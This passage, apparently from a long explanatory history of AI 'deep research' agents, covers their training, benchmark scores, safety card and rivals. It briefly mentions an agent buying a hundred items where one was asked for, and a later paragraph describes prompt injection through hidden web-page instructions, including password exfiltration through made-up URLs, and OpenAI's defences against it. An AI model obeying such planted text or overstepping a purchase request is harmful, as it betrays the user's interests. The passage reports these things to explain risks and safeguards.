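where *b* is the average reward for that question. The sum points in the direction that makes every move in the run more likely. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then *b* is 0.25. Each move in the two successful runs gets a push of +0.75, and each move in the six failures gets a push of −0.25. Some pushes are undeserved, because a successful run can include a pointless search. Over many runs these cancel out, and the useful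 habits remain. Nobody has to write down what the habits are.

OpenAI published part of the log from one GAIA question, which illustrates these habits. The agent has to identify the nano-compound studied in a 2012 conference paper in the journal *Scientific Reports* that doesn't mention plasmons. It tries the journal's search filters and reaches a page that won't load properly, so it considers looking for a cached copy. It works out that the papers come from a European materials-science meeting, finds what seems to be a collection of four, starts ruling out those about plasmons, and checks a research group's website for a list. A hand-drawn graph could handle any one of these problems if its designer had anticipated it.

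Fulford and Tobin did not claim that training is always better. Fulford said a fixed sequence makes a lot of sense for a predictable workflow. Tobin would put firm rules, such as a ban on the model ever touching a particular database, into ordinary code.

Their general argument is persuasive, and it fits the later result from Allabadi and colleagues, who reached 10% on hard web questions with scaffolding alone. But OpenAI did not publish results for o3 with the same tools and no research training, which would show how much the training added. Fulford herself said that much of the agent's analytical ability came from o3. Hugging Face's attempt, which had no training of its own, scored 55.15% on GAIA, according to *Agents Go Deep*. It also used a different model, so the 12-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of training either.

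### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI described its training method only in outline. Neither the launch post nor the system card gives the number of training tasks, the rubrics, the learning algorithm, the computing power or the code that ran the loop. Tobin called high-quality datasets one of the "hidden keys to success", so the tasks were probably the most valuable part of what OpenAI withheld. Users saw only summaries of the model's reasoning, written by a second model, o3-mini. This also gave rivals less to train on.

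The outline was still useful to a competitor because it showed that the method worked, which tools were enough, and that another model could grade open-ended reports. Fulford later told Sequoia Capital that reinforcement learning needs very little data compared with the text used to train a language model initially. A small team with a good reasoning model and a few well-made tasks could therefore hope to do something similar, though few companies outside OpenAI had such a model in February 2025.

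### Results at launch

Google had launched without a score. OpenAI published several, starting with Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | HLE score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 26.6% | Browsing and Python |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 13.0% | Text-only questions |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.4% | Text-only questions, no tools |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.1% | No tools |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | |

Deep research scored almost three times as high as o1, but the two differed in at least three ways: deep research used a newer model, was trained for research, and had access to the web and a calculator. Access to sources can raise a score on its own. The largest gains over o1 were in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics. Fulford described the model looking up equations before doing a physics calculation, or similar works before answering a question about literature.

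OpenAI compared its agent with the best earlier result on the public leaderboard for GAIA, a benchmark that requires tools. OpenAI's table labels that result "Previous SOTA" (state of the art) and doesn't name the system or its maker.

| GAIA result | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 67.92% | 67.44% | 42.31% | 63.64% |
| Deep research, one attempt (pass@1) | 74.29% | 69.06% | 47.6% | 67.36% |
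| Deep research, consensus of 64 attempts | 78.66% | 73.21% | 58.03% | 72.57% |

The first two rows are the fair comparison, and they differ by 3.7 points. The percentages fit the 165 GAIA questions with public answers, of which the earlier system must have solved 105. Deep research solved about 111 on an average attempt, so it led by roughly six questions. A score near 65% on 165 questions has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 165), or about 3.7 points, the same size as the gap. That calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both systems answered the same questions, but the lead is still small. The improvement at Level 2, the largest group, was under two points.

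OpenAI reported in a footnote that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online and that it had blocked several websites to keep the test fair. This was the right precaution, though no one can be sure of blocking every copy.

OpenAI also wrote its own tasks in fields such as chemistry, linguistics and healthcare, and had experts in each field judge the answers. One chemist asked how two gases compete for space inside a glassy polymer and how well a standard model predicts this. The agent returned an explanation with equations and citations, which OpenAI estimated saved four hours.

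OpenAI's headline claim was that deep research had automated "multiple hours of difficult, manual investigation", but the charts below it showed a low pass rate. OpenAI grouped the tasks by economic value and by how long a person would need to do them, and experts passed fewer than 25% of the answers in every group.

OpenAI's chart shows the pass rate rising as the agent was allowed more tool calls, up to about 80. This supports OpenAI's decision to let the agent take half an hour. The pass rate also correlated more strongly with a task's economic value than with the hours it would take a person, and OpenAI concluded that different tasks are hard for models and for people. Customers therefore could not safely assume that the agent would find a task easy because a person could do it quickly.

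These results fit poorly with an estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that deep research could do a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks in the world. When interviewers at Sequoia Capital raised the estimate, Tobin was more cautious, saying that the agent couldn't do all of anyone's job but could save hours or sometimes days on parts of it.

The best outside evidence for OpenAI's lead over Google comes from Understanding AI, which sent 19 readers one report from each product without telling them which was which. Sixteen preferred OpenAI's. If the products were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 such tests. OpenAI's reports tended to be longer, from about 2,000 words to more than 18,000 for one on fantasy football, which may have impressed some readers. An antitrust lawyer compared her 8,000-word report favourably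 with the work of a newly qualified attorney and estimated that a person would need 15 to 20 hours to gather the same information.

### Limitations that OpenAI admitted

At launch, OpenAI warned that deep research could make up facts or draw wrong conclusions, though it did so less often than earlier ChatGPT models in OpenAI's own tests. The agent could also struggle to tell authoritative sources from rumours, and it often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Axios reported that some early users found mistakes in answers that depended on a particular date, such as who was on a team's roster.

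The system card has figures for two of these problems. On a set of questions about people, deep research was right 86% of the time, against 55% for o1, and made things up 13% of the time, against 20%. Search presumably accounts for much of the improvement. OpenAI thought the 13% was an overestimate, because some answers marked wrong were more up to date than the answer key. For example, the agent might correctly list a celebrity's new child.

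OpenAI's test for social bias included questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". Deep research got 63% of those right, while o1 got 96% and GPT-4o got 97%. OpenAI reported this as a measure of bias, but it also directly measures whether a model acknowledges uncertainty. The low score is a serious weakness in a research tool, because a confident paragraph with a citation looks the same to the reader whether or not the source settles the question.

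Fulford later named another shortcoming. Many people asked for several reports in one conversation, and the model didn't always handle this well.

### The system card

OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. In it, the company rated deep research Medium risk overall under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The ratings are Low, Medium, High and Critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, with safeguards in place, was Medium or lower in every category. Deep research was rated Medium in all four: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously.

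Deep research was the first model OpenAI had rated Medium for cybersecurity. OpenAI based the rating on more than 100 hacking exercises in which the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each exercise and no web access, deep research solved 82% of the high-school-level exercises, 55% of the college-level ones and 47% of the professional-level ones. With web access, it solved 92%, 91% and 70%, respectively.

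The model earned much of that second set of scores by finding other people's solutions online. OpenAI reviewed the runs with web access and removed those in which the model had found hints or answers. With those runs removed, the success rate on a single attempt fell from 56.8% to 39% for the college exercises and from 29.6% to 17.7% for the professional ones, and web access no longer made a clear difference. Models can find answers online in this way for any published benchmark, and few developers who report such scores have checked their runs this carefully.

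The model came closer to a High rating in biology. OpenAI rated it Medium because it found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do so, which would be rated High. But deep research solved only 28% of a set of problems about faulty laboratory procedures, compared with 42% for a typical scientist with a doctorate. Outside experts who tried the model also judged that it would not fully enable an average novice.

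A browsing agent is also much more exposed than an ordinary chatbot to prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions, such as an order to recommend a certain shop, and the agent obeys them. Before OpenAI trained the model to resist, such attacks worked 1.5% to 4% of the time in text and 5% to 19% when images were involved. Afterwards most kinds failed every time, and the most successful worked in 2.6% of tests. OpenAI also stopped the agent from making up web addresses, so that an attacker could not get it to send a user's password to a site as part of an address. OpenAI expected real attacks to be more sophisticated than the ones it tested.

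The other new problem is privacy, because an agent built to combine sources can put together someone's address, habits and relatives from different websites. On 55 hand-written test requests, the model followed OpenAI's rules on personal data 69% of the time without safeguards and 96% with them.

OpenAI had explained the card's timing in a note added to its announcement the day after the launch. There, OpenAI gave the Medium rating and promised the details when it opened deep research to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. The card adds that the first round of testing had revealed ways to improve the tests, and that OpenAI used the time before the wider release for more human and automated testing.

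This explains why Plus subscribers waited, but not why Pro subscribers could use the model for three weeks before anyone outside OpenAI could examine the evidence that it was safe. OpenAI already had the rating on 3 February and could have published the tests behind it. The high price and low query limit kept the number of users down, and OpenAI reasonably counted that as protection against mass persuasion, which requires volume. It protects much less against someone planning a single attack, who might need only a few reports. Still, OpenAI eventually released 35 pages of safety results, while Google had released none for its own agent.

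### Cheaper access and the move into o3

Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, got deep research on the day the system card came out. On 24 April OpenAI raised the limits to 25 queries a month for Plus and 250 for Pro, and gave free users five. It could do this because it had built a "lightweight" version on o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, which took over once a subscriber had used up their queries on the full version. A Plus or Pro subscriber who used the whole allowance now paid 80 cents a query, down from $2 in February, though many of those queries went to the smaller model.

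Fulford said the public version of o3 was good at searching because OpenAI had trained it with deep research's tools and browsing data, according to Inference by Sequoia. Anyone using o3 for an ordinary question therefore benefited from some of the same skill. In June 2025 OpenAI let outside developers build deep research into their own software, about six months before Google did the same.

### The merger with Operator

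Two weeks before deep research, OpenAI had launched Operator, an agent that uses websites by looking at the screen and clicking. Operator was poor at reading long articles. Deep research read quickly, but its text browser couldn't fill in forms or make sense of highly visual pages. The Operator team found many user requests like "Research this trip for me, then book it", Casey Chu of that team told Sequoia Capital. Deep research users often wanted it to read sources behind a paywall, which Operator could do.

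The teams merged, and on 17 July 2025 OpenAI released their joint product, ChatGPT agent. It has a text browser, a visual browser and a command line, all on one virtual computer, so a file downloaded with one tool is available to the others. To book a restaurant, it might read reviews in the text browser, then use the visual one to look at photos of the food and check for free tables. OpenAI trained the model as it had trained deep research, by rewarding finished tasks, and left it to learn when to use each tool. Sun found that skills carried over from one kind of task to another, which is an argument for one general agent over several specialised ones.

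Acting on the web is riskier than reading it. Fulford gave the example of an agent that is asked to buy one item and buys a hundred to make sure the user is satisfied. OpenAI had the agent ask permission before actions that could do harm, and added a monitor that stops a run if something looks suspicious. The agent also had surprising difficulty picking a date from a calendar. The original deep research stayed in the menu for people who only wanted a report.

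### GPT-5.2 and after

Deep research ran on o3 and o4-mini for a year. On 10 February 2026 OpenAI moved it to GPT-5.2, its newer general model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports. Users could now limit a search to websites they trusted, connect other apps as sources, and interrupt a run to redirect it. They could also edit a research plan before the run began, according to the release note reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026). Google's agent had let users edit the plan since its launch 14 months earlier. OpenAI scheduled the removal of the original o3 version for 26 March.

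OpenAI soon retired GPT-5.2 too, removing it from ChatGPT in June 2026 and moving existing conversations to GPT-5.5, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). On its help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says only that deep research uses "the latest models" and that users can choose an older one. The agent still asks clarifying questions and now also proposes a research plan. It can read from connected apps such as Google Drive but cannot change their contents. The number of reports users can request depends on their subscription.

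Deep research is now one of many agents in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that GPT-6 arrived in ordinary chats on 7 October, a week after the company introduced "dots", agents that have their own cloud computers and keep working on a goal between conversations. Successors to dots may well do more research than the original deep research product, but users can still type "/Deepresearch" to get a cited report.

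## The open-source versions built within days

On 4 February 2025, two days after OpenAI's launch, Hugging Face published an open-source version called Open Deep Research. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) says that OpenAI's agent "blew our minds" but that OpenAI had disclosed little about its scaffold, so the team gave itself 24 hours to reproduce the results and publish the code.

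The results it referred to were mainly OpenAI's 67.36% score on GAIA. *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher* (Gulati, 2025) points out that nobody had made a significant attempt to copy Google's agent in December. Google had not published a score, so there was no specific result to match.

### What Hugging Face started with

The 24-hour effort built on about seven months of earlier work. Aymeric Roucher, who led the project, already had an agent for GAIA in June 2024. The code index Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to June 27. Hugging Face's *Our Transformers Code Agent beats the GAIA benchmark!* (2024) describes a manager agent that worked on the question and passed web searches to a second agent. The second agent returned only useful information, because most of the text on a web page is irrelevant to the question.

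Every two steps, the manager listed the facts it had and those it still needed, then wrote a new plan. Scores went up when the team hid the old plan from the model, which otherwise tended to reuse it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this agent got 44.2% of GAIA's public questions right.

Roucher's team turned the code into a small library, smolagents, and released it on 31 December 2024, according to noze's *SmolAgents*. The library works with any language model. For Open Deep Research, the team added a text-only web browser and a file reader from Microsoft's Magentic-One and hardly changed either. The team had borrowed the same kinds of tools from Microsoft's AutoGen project in 2024, and estimated then that doing so had saved weeks of work.

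The model was OpenAI's o1. Hugging Face's announcement doesn't mention this, but LatestLY's *Hugging Face Releases ‘Open Deep Research’ Agent As Open-Source* (2025) does, and Futurism quotes Roucher's remark that the agent "worked well" with o1. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* incorrectly reports that Hugging Face relied on open-source models. Anyone could read and change the scaffold, but the score depended on OpenAI's closed model.

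### Actions written as code

Most agents at the time wrote each tool call in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Hugging Face's manager agent instead wrote a short Python program that called tools as functions. The idea came from a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues.

Suppose an agent has to find out which of three countries sells a certain phone most cheaply, in dollars and with tax included. It has one tool for prices, one for tax rates and one for exchange rates. Its first JSON request might be:

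```
{"tool": "get_price", "arguments": {"country": "Japan"}}
```

The agent needs nine such requests, three for each country. If it makes one per step, the scaffold has to call the model nine times, each time with a longer context, and the model still has the arithmetic to do at the end. In Python the whole job fits into one step:

```
totals = {}
for country in ["Japan", "Germany", "India"]:
    price = get_price(country)
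    tax = get_tax(country)
    rate = get_dollar_rate(country)
    totals[country] = price * (1 + tax) * rate
print(min(totals, key=totals.get))
```

Only the name of the cheapest country goes back into the context. With 50 countries, the JSON version would need 150 requests, while the program would need only a longer list.

Using code rarely saves this much in research, because the agent often can't choose its next search until it has read the last page. Hugging Face cites Wang and colleagues' finding that code takes 30% fewer steps on average, which makes a run about 30% cheaper. In 2024 the company had kept JSON for its browsing agent, since scrolling and opening pages happen one at a time. Code also lets the model store an image under a name and use it again four steps later, and the model has seen a great deal of code in training.

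Running whatever program a model writes is also risky. Hugging Face gave the example of a model that erases all your personal files and replaces them with *Dune* lore. For the 2024 agent, the team wrote its own Python interpreter, which goes through a program piece by piece and stops at any operation the developer hasn't explicitly allowed. It also stops after a set number of operations, in case the model has written an infinite loop.

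### What the GAIA scores show

All scores below are for GAIA's validation set, the 165 questions with public answers. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| System | Model | Score | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2024 | GPT-4o | 44.2% | 73 |
| Magentic-One | Not trained for research | About 46% | 76 |
| Open Deep Research, JSON actions | o1 | 33% | 54 |
| Open Deep Research, code actions | o1 | 55.15% | 91 |
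| OpenAI deep research | Early o3, trained for research | 67.36% | 111 |

Switching the agent's actions from JSON to code raised the score by 22 points with the same model and tools. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase is also nearly twice the remaining gap between Hugging Face and OpenAI. On this benchmark, the scaffold can therefore affect scores as much as a new generation of models.

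But using JSON probably doesn't lower every agent's score by 22 points. The JSON version did worse than Hugging Face's agent from seven months earlier, which had a weaker model and used JSON for its browsing. The drop was probably so large because the team had designed the new setup around code and then swapped in JSON without adjusting much else.

Hugging Face also credited code for most of its 9-point lead over Magentic-One, but that evidence is weaker. Each score has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points (√(3.9² + 3.9²)), and the lead is less than twice that. The two systems also differ in ways other than their action format.

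The 12-point gap between Hugging Face and OpenAI is even harder to attribute, because the model, the training and the tools all differed. Hugging Face suspected that OpenAI's agent was "probably boosted" by the visual browser from Operator, and planned to build something similar next. But OpenAI's agent also used a simple text browser, so the model and its training are more likely explanations. In later runs by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Hugging Face's scaffold reached 62.8% with GPT-5, still below OpenAI's February score. This suggests that the research training helped, but not by how much.

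Agents also tend to score higher on the public questions. Hugging Face's 2024 agent dropped from 44.2% on those to 33.3% on the questions whose answers GAIA's makers keep secret. Magentic-One scored 46%, compared with the 38% that Microsoft had reported. Hugging Face did not publish a score for Open Deep Research on the questions with secret answers, and it noted that nobody knew how OpenAI's agent would do on them either.

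An earlier result makes GAIA a weaker test of what OpenAI had achieved. On 23 December, McKinney (2024) announced in *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard* that a commercial agent from the software company H2O.ai had scored 65%. It was a single agent that wrote its actions as code, ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had not been trained to do research. The score seems to be for the secret questions, since McKinney's comparison lists Hugging Face's agent at 33%. H2O.ai's agent may well be the one that OpenAI listed, without a name, as the previous best.

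H2O.ai ran each question three times and took a majority vote, so its 65% isn't a pass@1 score. Even so, H2O.ai had used a good scaffold around an ordinary model to come close to OpenAI's GAIA result about six weeks before OpenAI published it. GAIA was a convenient target for Hugging Face, but it was a poor test for distinguishing agents trained for research from those that only had good prompts.

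### Jina AI's loop

*Within hours, open source AI developer releases tool* (Buntz, 2025) reported on 3 February that Han Xiao, chief executive of the search technology company Jina AI, had "replicated" OpenAI's agent. On X, Xiao described OpenAI's product as "just a search+read+reasoning in a while-loop, right?" His version, node-DeepResearch, used Google's small Gemini Flash model for reasoning, Jina's Reader to turn web pages into text, and Brave and DuckDuckGo for search.

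Xiao had started before OpenAI's launch. Ecosyste.ms dates his repository to 26 January, a week earlier. In an early copy of the repository, Jina AI's *DeepResearch* (2025), one file was last changed on 26 January and another on 31 January. The rest were last changed between 3 and 6 February, which fits Buntz's account that Xiao did most of the work after the launch.

Xiao had also tried to build a report writer in the summer of 2024. According to *A Practical Guide to Implementing DeepSearch/DeepResearch* (Xiao, 2025), the program drew up a table of contents, wrote all the sections in parallel, and then revised each one in light of the others. He tested it on Jina's competitors and product strategy, which he knew very well. The reports were repetitive and contained severe hallucinations. Xiao judged them "useless and time-wasting" and never released the program.

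At each step of node-DeepResearch, the model chooses whether to search, read a page, break the question into smaller ones, or answer. Smaller questions go into a queue ahead of the original, and every answer goes into one shared context, where it is available for later questions. To find out whether Cohere, Jina AI or Voyage is the biggest company, the model might first look up how many people each employs, then return to the comparison. This example took 13 steps in Xiao's demonstration.

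The surrounding code keeps the model from going in circles. If there are no unread links, the model can't choose to open a page. A separate call to the model judges each proposed answer, and after a rejection the model has to search or think further before trying again. Xiao found that rewriting the search queries was surprisingly important. A good rewrite picked out keywords and also covered other languages and kinds of pages where the answer might be.

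After too many failed attempts, Xiao's program enters "beast mode", which removes every option except answering and adds a prompt in capital letters telling the model to commit to something. This guarantees an answer, but it's a doubtful feature for research. OpenAI's agent already had trouble indicating when it was uncertain, and Xiao's program prevents the model from declining to answer when the evidence is likely to be thinnest.

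An early version of the project's documentation, which Pkg Stats' *node-deepresearch* preserves, gives the program's only published score, 75%, against 0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone. The score is hard to interpret because Xiao wrote the questions himself, about Jina AI, and removed any that language models could already answer, which guaranteed the zero. The program also left Xiao out when he asked it to list Jina's employees. An average run in the test took four steps and about 69,000 tokens, compared with 428 tokens for a direct answer.

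Jina's program returned short answers with links. Xiao considered writing long reports a separate problem, which involved issues such as structure, consistent terms and repetition. He thought it was less interesting for a search company.

### David Zhang's deep-research

David Zhang began his version after OpenAI's launch. According to Ecosyste.ms, he created his repository, deep-research, at 01:27 UTC on 4 February and updated it 48 minutes later. He promised "the same capability without paying $200".

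Zhang, who goes by dzhng on GitHub, writes in the documentation for *Open Deep Research* that he wanted the simplest possible deep research agent, in fewer than 500 lines of code. The user sets a breadth, which controls how many searches the program makes in a round, and a depth, which controls how many rounds it makes. The program searches, extracts findings and new directions, and repeats the process on each direction. At the end it writes a report. Unlike Xiao's program, it at least attempts the whole product.

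A search that keeps branching can become very large. If each search led to four more, three rounds would take 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 searches. Xiao rejected this design because he saw no good rule for dividing the budget among the smaller questions. Zhang's settings limit the search, but the user has to guess in advance how hard the question will be. OpenAI had trained its model to work that out during the search.

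About two weeks later, in *The Agent Deep Dive*, Jannik (2025) compared Zhang's program with the products from OpenAI and Perplexity and found OpenAI's reasoning significantly stronger. Zhang does not seem to have published a benchmark score.

A team under Chao Huang at the University of Hong Kong released another open-source version, Auto Deep Research, in the spring. The HKU Institute of Data Science (2025), part of the same university, claims that it performed comparably to OpenAI's agent and stayed near the top of the GAIA rankings. The Decoder also counts GPT Researcher among the open-source versions of OpenAI's agent, but that project was almost two years old.

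### Had anyone replicated OpenAI's product?

The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica* claims that Hugging Face had "already matched the benchmark performance" of OpenAI's agent, but the two scores it gives a few paragraphs later are 12 points apart. Futurism reported the gap correctly but still concluded that OpenAI's tools had become replaceable. Buntz admitted that no comparison of Jina's program with OpenAI's was available, which makes the word "replicated" questionable.

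The open-source developers reproduced the loop and the basic tools for searching the web and reading text, and Zhang's program also wrote reports. Most of these parts had existed before February, in GPT Researcher, Magentic-One and Hugging Face's earlier agent.

None of the open-source versions reproduced the trained model. In the Hacker News discussion *Open Deep Research* (2025), Latent Space co-host swyx complained that people were overhyping their "superficial repros". He thought they lacked long-range planning learned through reinforcement learning, which even DeepSeek's open models did not provide. He said OpenAI typically first builds a version using only prompts, then trains a model to improve on it. Fulford's account of deep research fits this, since her team's first demo only prompted existing models. Hugging Face had rebuilt roughly that first stage, with a much better model than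 OpenAI had when it made the demo.

Reliability was a more immediate problem. People who tried Hugging Face's online demo waited in a queue of more than 100 users, in one case for about an hour per question, and then got an error message. The reporter from Tom's Guide also got an error. The model could take in 128,000 tokens, but the agent had collected 419,624 in one run and 709,582 in another. Either amount would have fitted into the million-token window of Google's agent. Hugging Face knew about the danger, because it had designed its 2024 agent to keep useless text away from the manager, but 24 hours was evidently not enough to deal with it.

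Running the program at home was not much easier. Several people reported errors and asked for instructions. Gulati got far enough to write some, but needed still-unreleased code from Hugging Face's smolagents library, as well as keys for three outside services. Swyx said that most people would rather pay $20 to $200 a month than go to this trouble.

Hugging Face's version also lacked full browsing. The company called its browser "extremely simple" and expected to need one that could see pages and click on them. It was generally more careful than the press about what it had achieved, calling OpenAI's product "a massive achievement" in its announcement and warning that an open reproduction would take time.

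### What became of the projects

Hugging Face's program remains available as an example in the smolagents library. In late 2025 its documentation, *Open Deep Research*, still described it as an "open replication" and listed its score as 55%, compared with OpenAI's 67%. The project has been useful mainly as a standard scaffold for comparing models, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard did.

Zhang's version became popular. The software directory MeshKore lists it with 18,732 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and shows activity as late as April 2026. Its small size probably helped, since a developer can read all of it in an afternoon and build on it. Jina AI turned its loop into a hosted service that developers could call from their own programs. The company has since become part of Elastic, a larger search business.

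GAIA no longer separates the best systems very well. In June 2026, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) reported a score of 93.36% on the secret questions, slightly above the 92% that people scored in 2023. As the title suggests, the company contributed a scaffold that can use models from different providers.

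## Perplexity, xAI and the Western companies that followed

Perplexity launched its Deep Research on 14 February 2025, 12 days after OpenAI. xAI showed DeepSearch three days later, Microsoft announced its agent in March, and Anthropic announced its agent in April. Unlike most of the open-source developers, all four already had customers and a product to add an agent to, but they got their models from different sources.

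| Product | Days after OpenAI's launch | Model | What else the company brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 12 | Customised DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China | A search product and its index of the web |
| xAI DeepSearch | 15 | Its own Grok 3 | Access to posts on X |
| Microsoft Researcher | 51 (announcement) | OpenAI's deep research model | Customers' emails, files and meetings |
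| Anthropic Research | 72 | Its own Claude | A scaffold that runs several agents at once |

### Perplexity Deep Research

Perplexity had most of the parts of a deep research agent before OpenAI launched its own. According to Contrary Research, Perplexity's main product searched the web for each question, used language models to interpret the question and summarise the results, and returned a short answer with citations. Pro Search could already plan several searches and run them in order. Subscribers could use models from other companies, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, according to *Perplexity AI's Deep Research feature is available now* in Tom's Guide, so the software did not depend on one developer's model. Perplexity mainly lacked a cheap model that could reason through dozens of searches.

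In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 for anyone to download. On 27 January, six days before OpenAI launched its deep research agent, Perplexity added R1 to Pro Search "to support deep web research", according to a post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Perplexity launches US hosted DeepSeek R1, hints at EU hosting soon* (2025). Perplexity ran the model on servers in the United States.

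On 3 February, the day after OpenAI's launch, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, wrote that a custom version of R1 could easily power "something like Deep Research at 10-100x lower pricing". He later reposted this with the word "done" and a checkmark, according to Creative Collaboration's *Perplexity’s new Deep Research tool is powered by DeepSeek R1* (2025). AI在线's *Perplexity 免费推出 Deep Research* reports that he publicly thanked DeepSeek. The Decoder's *Perplexity uses Deepseek-R1 to offer Deep Research 10 times cheaper than OpenAI* says only that the product "likely" ran on R1, but Srinivas's posts leave little doubt that it did.

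Those posts don't explain what was custom about the model. Perplexity knew how to retrain R1, because in the same month it published R1 1776, a version that would discuss subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes this as fine-tuning that widened the model's scope without making it worse overall. Training a model on whole research tasks is different, and Perplexity may not have done that for Deep Research.

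In *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, Willison (2025) wrote that the Google, OpenAI and Perplexity products "all do effectively the same thing", collecting information from many websites and using prompts and a long context to turn it into a report. He had predicted in January that existing models were good enough for this and that Google's product would attract competition. He was right about both, but his description omits the training that OpenAI considered its main advance.

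### Price and published scores

At launch, a run of Perplexity's Deep Research took two to four minutes and involved dozens of searches and hundreds of sources, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025). Anyone could run five a day for free, and Pro subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could run 500.

A Perplexity subscriber who ran 100 reports a month, the most OpenAI allowed, paid 20 cents for each, a tenth of OpenAI's price. A subscriber would have to run 1,000 a month to pay 2 cents each, a hundredth of OpenAI's price and the other end of Srinivas's range. These are prices rather than costs, so they don't show how much cheaper R1 was to run. Some of the saving must also have come from doing less work, since OpenAI's agent ran for much longer.

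Perplexity reported 21.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, though The Decoder and AI在线 both give 20.5%. OpenAI's agent had scored 26.6%, 5.5 points above Perplexity's reported figure. The test had about 3,000 questions at the time, so the standard error of that gap is about 1.1 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, Perplexity had more than doubled the 9.4% that DeepSeek-R1 scored on the text-only questions without tools. It did so in under two weeks, with web access and any changes it had made to the model.

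The company also advertised a score of 93.9% on SimpleQA, a set of several thousand short factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test what models know from memory. Perplexity's agent could look up the answers, while the models on its chart could not, and The Decoder called the comparison misleading. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), a launch post from the following week, six models answering from memory scored between 21.7% and 44.3%. Most of the gap comes from being able to look up the answers. Data Phoenix's *Perplexity has jumped into the research assistant trend* points out that the same problem affects most of Perplexity's comparisons on HLE, where OpenAI's agent was the only other system with internet access.

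### What users gave up

In *Thoughts on Perplexity Deep Research, after 24 hours of heavy use*, the software engineer U-Zyn Chua (2025) wrote that he was happy with the product. He found that runs usually took 5 to 20 minutes, perhaps because so many people were trying it. The reports were about 1,000 words long, roughly half as long as OpenAI's shortest in the Understanding AI test. He partly liked being able to read a Perplexity report in two or three minutes, but he often had to ask follow-up questions.

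He was less happy that the agent started without asking him any questions. When he wanted the early history of the web, it gave him a broad account of ARPANET and the internet, and he couldn't correct it until the whole report was finished. It also cited Reddit often unless he excluded social media.

A test at the United Nations University went much worse. The evaluator asked the free version to compare xAI's Grok 3 with rival models, using only scholarly sources. It scanned 120 academic websites and cited eight sources. None were relevant, and one was about a music centre in Banda Aceh, Indonesia. When the evaluator allowed other kinds of sources, the agent reviewed 130 and cited four Reddit links. The evaluator then asked where the figures in one table came from, and the agent gave three links that had not been in the report and that didn't explain the figures.

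Grok 3 was only days old, so there can't have been much scholarship about it. Perplexity's agent should have reported that, but it wrote a confident report anyway. Similarly, OpenAI's agent often failed to answer "unknown" when it should have.

Other early users complained of outdated and inaccurate data, according to Creative Collaboration. Perplexity had advertised the product for finance, where current and accurate data matters a great deal, and Srinivas promised to fix the problem. The Decoder found a subtler mistake in a report that credited the AI critic Gary Marcus with the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender and her co-authors wrote that paper, but a reader who didn't already know this would have had no reason to check.

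The best systematic comparison from 2025 fits these impressions fairly well. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, had experienced specialists write 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. A language model then compared each agent's report with a good reference report on the same task, using criteria and weights that it had drawn up for that task. If the agent's report gets *S* points and the reference gets *S*ref, the published score is

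100 × *S* / (*S* + *S*ref)

A score of 50 therefore means that the report was as good as the reference. This scoring method makes differences in quality look smaller. Perplexity's 42.25 is less than 8 points below 50 but corresponds to only about 73% of the reference's points (0.4225 / 0.5775).

| Agent | Report score | Share of the reference's points, roughly | Citations that supported the claim | Supported citations per report |
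|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 48.88 | 96% | 81% | 111 |
| OpenAI | 46.98 | 89% | 78% | 41 |
| Perplexity | 42.25 | 73% | 90% | 31 |
| xAI (Deeper Search) | 40.24 | 67% | 84% | 8 |

Google's first place is suspect, because its own agent wrote the reference reports and Gemini was the judge. The comparison between OpenAI and Perplexity is less affected by this problem. Perplexity trailed OpenAI by about six points on comprehensiveness and on depth of insight, but only three on readability and on following instructions. Its reports were easy enough to read but had less in them, as one would expect from a shorter run.

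Perplexity did best on citations. About one in ten of its citations failed to support the claim, compared with more than one in five of OpenAI's. The measure covers only whether the cited page supports the sentence, so even a Reddit comment can count as full support for a sentence about its author's opinion. This result is therefore compatible with the poor one at the United Nations University.

Du and colleagues also tested Sonar Reasoning Pro, Perplexity's ordinary search model with reasoning. It scored 40.22, two points lower than Deep Research, but only 39% of its citations were accurate. For Perplexity, the longer research process improved the sourcing far more than the writing.

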